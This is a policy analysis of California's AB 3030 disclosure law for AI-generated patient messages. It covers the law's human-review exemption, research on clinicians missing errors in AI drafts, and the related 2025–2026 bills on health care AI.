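No senator questioned the human-review exemption at the bill's last policy hearing, in June 2024, although AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed". A doctor who compares a draft with the patient's chart and a doctor who skims the draft could both claim the exemption. The law does not require a record of the review. Any licensed or certified provider can do it, whether or not that person knows the patient or specializes in the problem. For example, a pharmacist could review a reply about an elbow x-ray, unless other rules on professional practice prevented it.

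The exemption also covers the San Diego pilot, which Calderon used as an example when she presented the bill. AB 3030 would not have required a notice on replies that the pilot's doctors had read, so the health system's voluntary disclosure went further than the law requires.

Other health systems have used AI in much the same way. Live trials of AI-drafted replies took place mainly in Epic's message inbox, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In April 2026, staff of the Assembly Committee on Health (2026) described a similar process: the software suggests a response and a clinician reviews it before sending. The exemption therefore probably removes the duty to disclose for most AI-assisted portal replies. It has much less effect on systems that communicate with patients directly.

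| Communication | What AB 3030 requires |
|---|---|
| AI-drafted portal reply that a doctor reads and sends | Nothing |
| AI-written explanation of a test result, sent automatically | Disclaimer at the beginning, plus contact instructions |
| Hospital chatbot discussing a patient's symptoms | Disclaimer on display throughout, plus contact instructions |
| AI telephone call about a patient's dialysis | Spoken disclaimer at the start and end, plus contact instructions |
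| AI-written appointment reminder | Nothing, because the message is administrative |
| Health chatbot that a software company offers to consumers | Nothing, because the company is not a covered provider |

Companies are already developing AI for such telephone calls. The committee's staff described Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents contact patients on behalf of health care providers. Its agent Andrew talks patients through starting dialysis, and its agent Ben helps them manage chronic conditions. If a California hospital used Andrew, the calls would almost certainly need the disclaimer.

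The last row of the table may matter more now than it did in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced health products, some of which connect directly to a consumer's medical records. The Health Committee's staff suggested in their analysis of AB 3030 that a general consumer-protection rule might handle AI disclosure effectively. Such a rule could have covered these products too.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

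According to the Assembly Committee on Health, the California Nurses Association argued for AB 1979 by rejecting the "false promise" of a human in the loop, where AI makes the substantive decision and a clinician is "left to supervise or sign off". The union wanted a "human in command", meaning that the clinician makes the decision. It was discussing a different bill, but its argument also applies to AB 3030's exemption, which treats a clinician's review as a reason not to tell the patient about the AI.

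Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of review works. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. The researchers then checked whether these errors remained in the replies the physicians "sent."

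In a simulation reported in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, so some seem to have edited a draft and still left the error in. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. The simulation was small, with only four errors, and cannot show how often real drafts are wrong. But it tested almost exactly the task on which AB 3030's exemption depends.

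Research on medical images has found a similar problem that psychologists call automation bias, in which people rely too much on a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

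Reading a mammogram is different from checking a message, and the review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice. Still, experience made a large difference in the experiment, and AB 3030 sets no minimum experience for reviewers.

The Health Committee's staff also cited a study of AI-assisted replies to cancer patients. The study suggested that physicians might adopt the software's assessment of a case rather than only use the software to word their own. If so, a clinician's approval is weaker evidence of independent judgment than the exemption's supporters assume.

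In live use, however, clinicians leave many of the software's drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, although better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

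These findings are only partly reassuring. A doctor can reject a draft because it is too long or obviously misses the point, but it is harder to notice that a fluent, sensible reply has left out a warning. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than those in the studies, which would help patients, but a reviewer who rarely finds an error may start to check less carefully.

This evidence is a better argument for using both disclosure and clinician review, as UC San Diego Health did, than for replacing one with the other. None of it suggests that patients would be better off without review. Some physicians in Biro's study corrected the errors, and a patient with only a disclaimer would probably have caught fewer.

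### Enforcement since January 2025

The Medical Board of California has posted information about AB 3030 on its website, according to its staff's August 2026 analysis of AB 1979. The analysis gives no figures for complaints or discipline under AB 3030, so it does not show how many physicians comply or whether the Board has penalized any.

Investigators would have trouble telling whether an AI-written message without a disclaimer was a violation or was exempt because a clinician had reviewed it, since AB 3030 does not require the provider to keep proof. Audit logs from electronic health records could supply some of the missing evidence. The New York researchers used such logs to find out which drafts clinicians had used. The logs might show that a nurse opened a draft and sent it a few seconds later, but they could not show how carefully she had read it.

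### Bills that went beyond disclosure

California's next laws on health care AI restricted what the systems could do. Mia Bonta's AB 489, which became law in 2025, prohibits AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as health care professionals. State licensing boards can take legal action against companies that develop or deploy these systems, whereas AB 3030 applies only to health care providers. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025) said health professionals, consumer privacy advocates and AI developers supported the bill. A hospital chatbot that displayed AB 3030's disclaimer but introduced itself as a nurse could still violate AB 489.

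Bonta's AB 1979 was much more contentious. Its March 2026 version would have prohibited health providers from using AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment, including communication that applied professional expertise to an individual patient's health. Read literally, it would have banned the AI-drafted reply about a potassium result, even if a nurse had corrected it.

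The dispute was again about whether a clinician's supervision was enough. The California Medical Association objected that the bill would prohibit AI tools even when a physician directly supervised them. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless legislators removed the prohibitions. Consumer Watchdog supported the bill, arguing that AI was reaching patients, often without their knowledge, and that existing safeguards were becoming blurred. The Health Committee's staff suggested prohibiting only AI that would "replace" professional judgment.

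Legislators narrowed the bill further. The 2 July version required providers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals could exercise independent judgment when using a clinical decision support system, which is software that makes predictions or recommendations about a patient's care. It prohibited AI from independently performing clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and from directing unlicensed staff to perform them. It kept the bill's privacy rule for health chatbots.

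By August the bill's supporters included the California Labor Federation and the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences, while the Medical Board was neutral. Epic and TechNet still opposed it, and the California Radiological Society was opposed unless amended. The California Hospital Association eventually became neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

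AB 1979 probably leaves the human-review exemption intact. A nurse who checks and corrects a draft is exercising her own judgment, so the AI is not acting "independently". The new law may have more effect on unreviewed messages that still need a disclaimer. If a chatbot assesses a patient's symptoms and recommends treatment by itself, AB 3030 requires the hospital to disclose the AI, but AB 1979 may prohibit the hospital from using it that way. The July version expressly allowed AI communication that involved no professional judgment, such as reminders and notices that a health record had changed.

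On the same day, Newsom signed SB 503, which requires developers and health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce bias in clinical decision support systems. AB 3030's disclaimer had done little about the risk of bias.

He vetoed AB 2575, Assemblymember Ortega's union-sponsored bill, which would have stopped defendants from blaming clinicians for failing to override an AI tool. The April version would have required providers to tell workers that they could override a clinical decision support system when their judgment called for it (California Assembly, 2026). It would also have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding the system or relying on it, and let workers take complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner.

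Health Access California supported AB 2575, citing research in which 65% of health facilities used AI models but only 9% had evaluated them for bias in real-world conditions. Opponents included the hospital and medical associations, ATA Action, Kaiser Permanente and the California Radiological Society. They called the bill too broad and impossible to implement, and said it would burden long-established tools such as medication safety alerts. The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly because it would have to obtain and track detailed information from software vendors.

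In his message vetoing AB 2575, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The message did not discuss the bill's liability provision, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. From January 2027, a clinic will have to take reasonable steps to preserve a nurse's judgment when an AI recommendation informs her care. But she will not have the bill's protection against retaliation for rejecting a recommendation, or its limit on blaming her if she accepts one and a patient is harmed.
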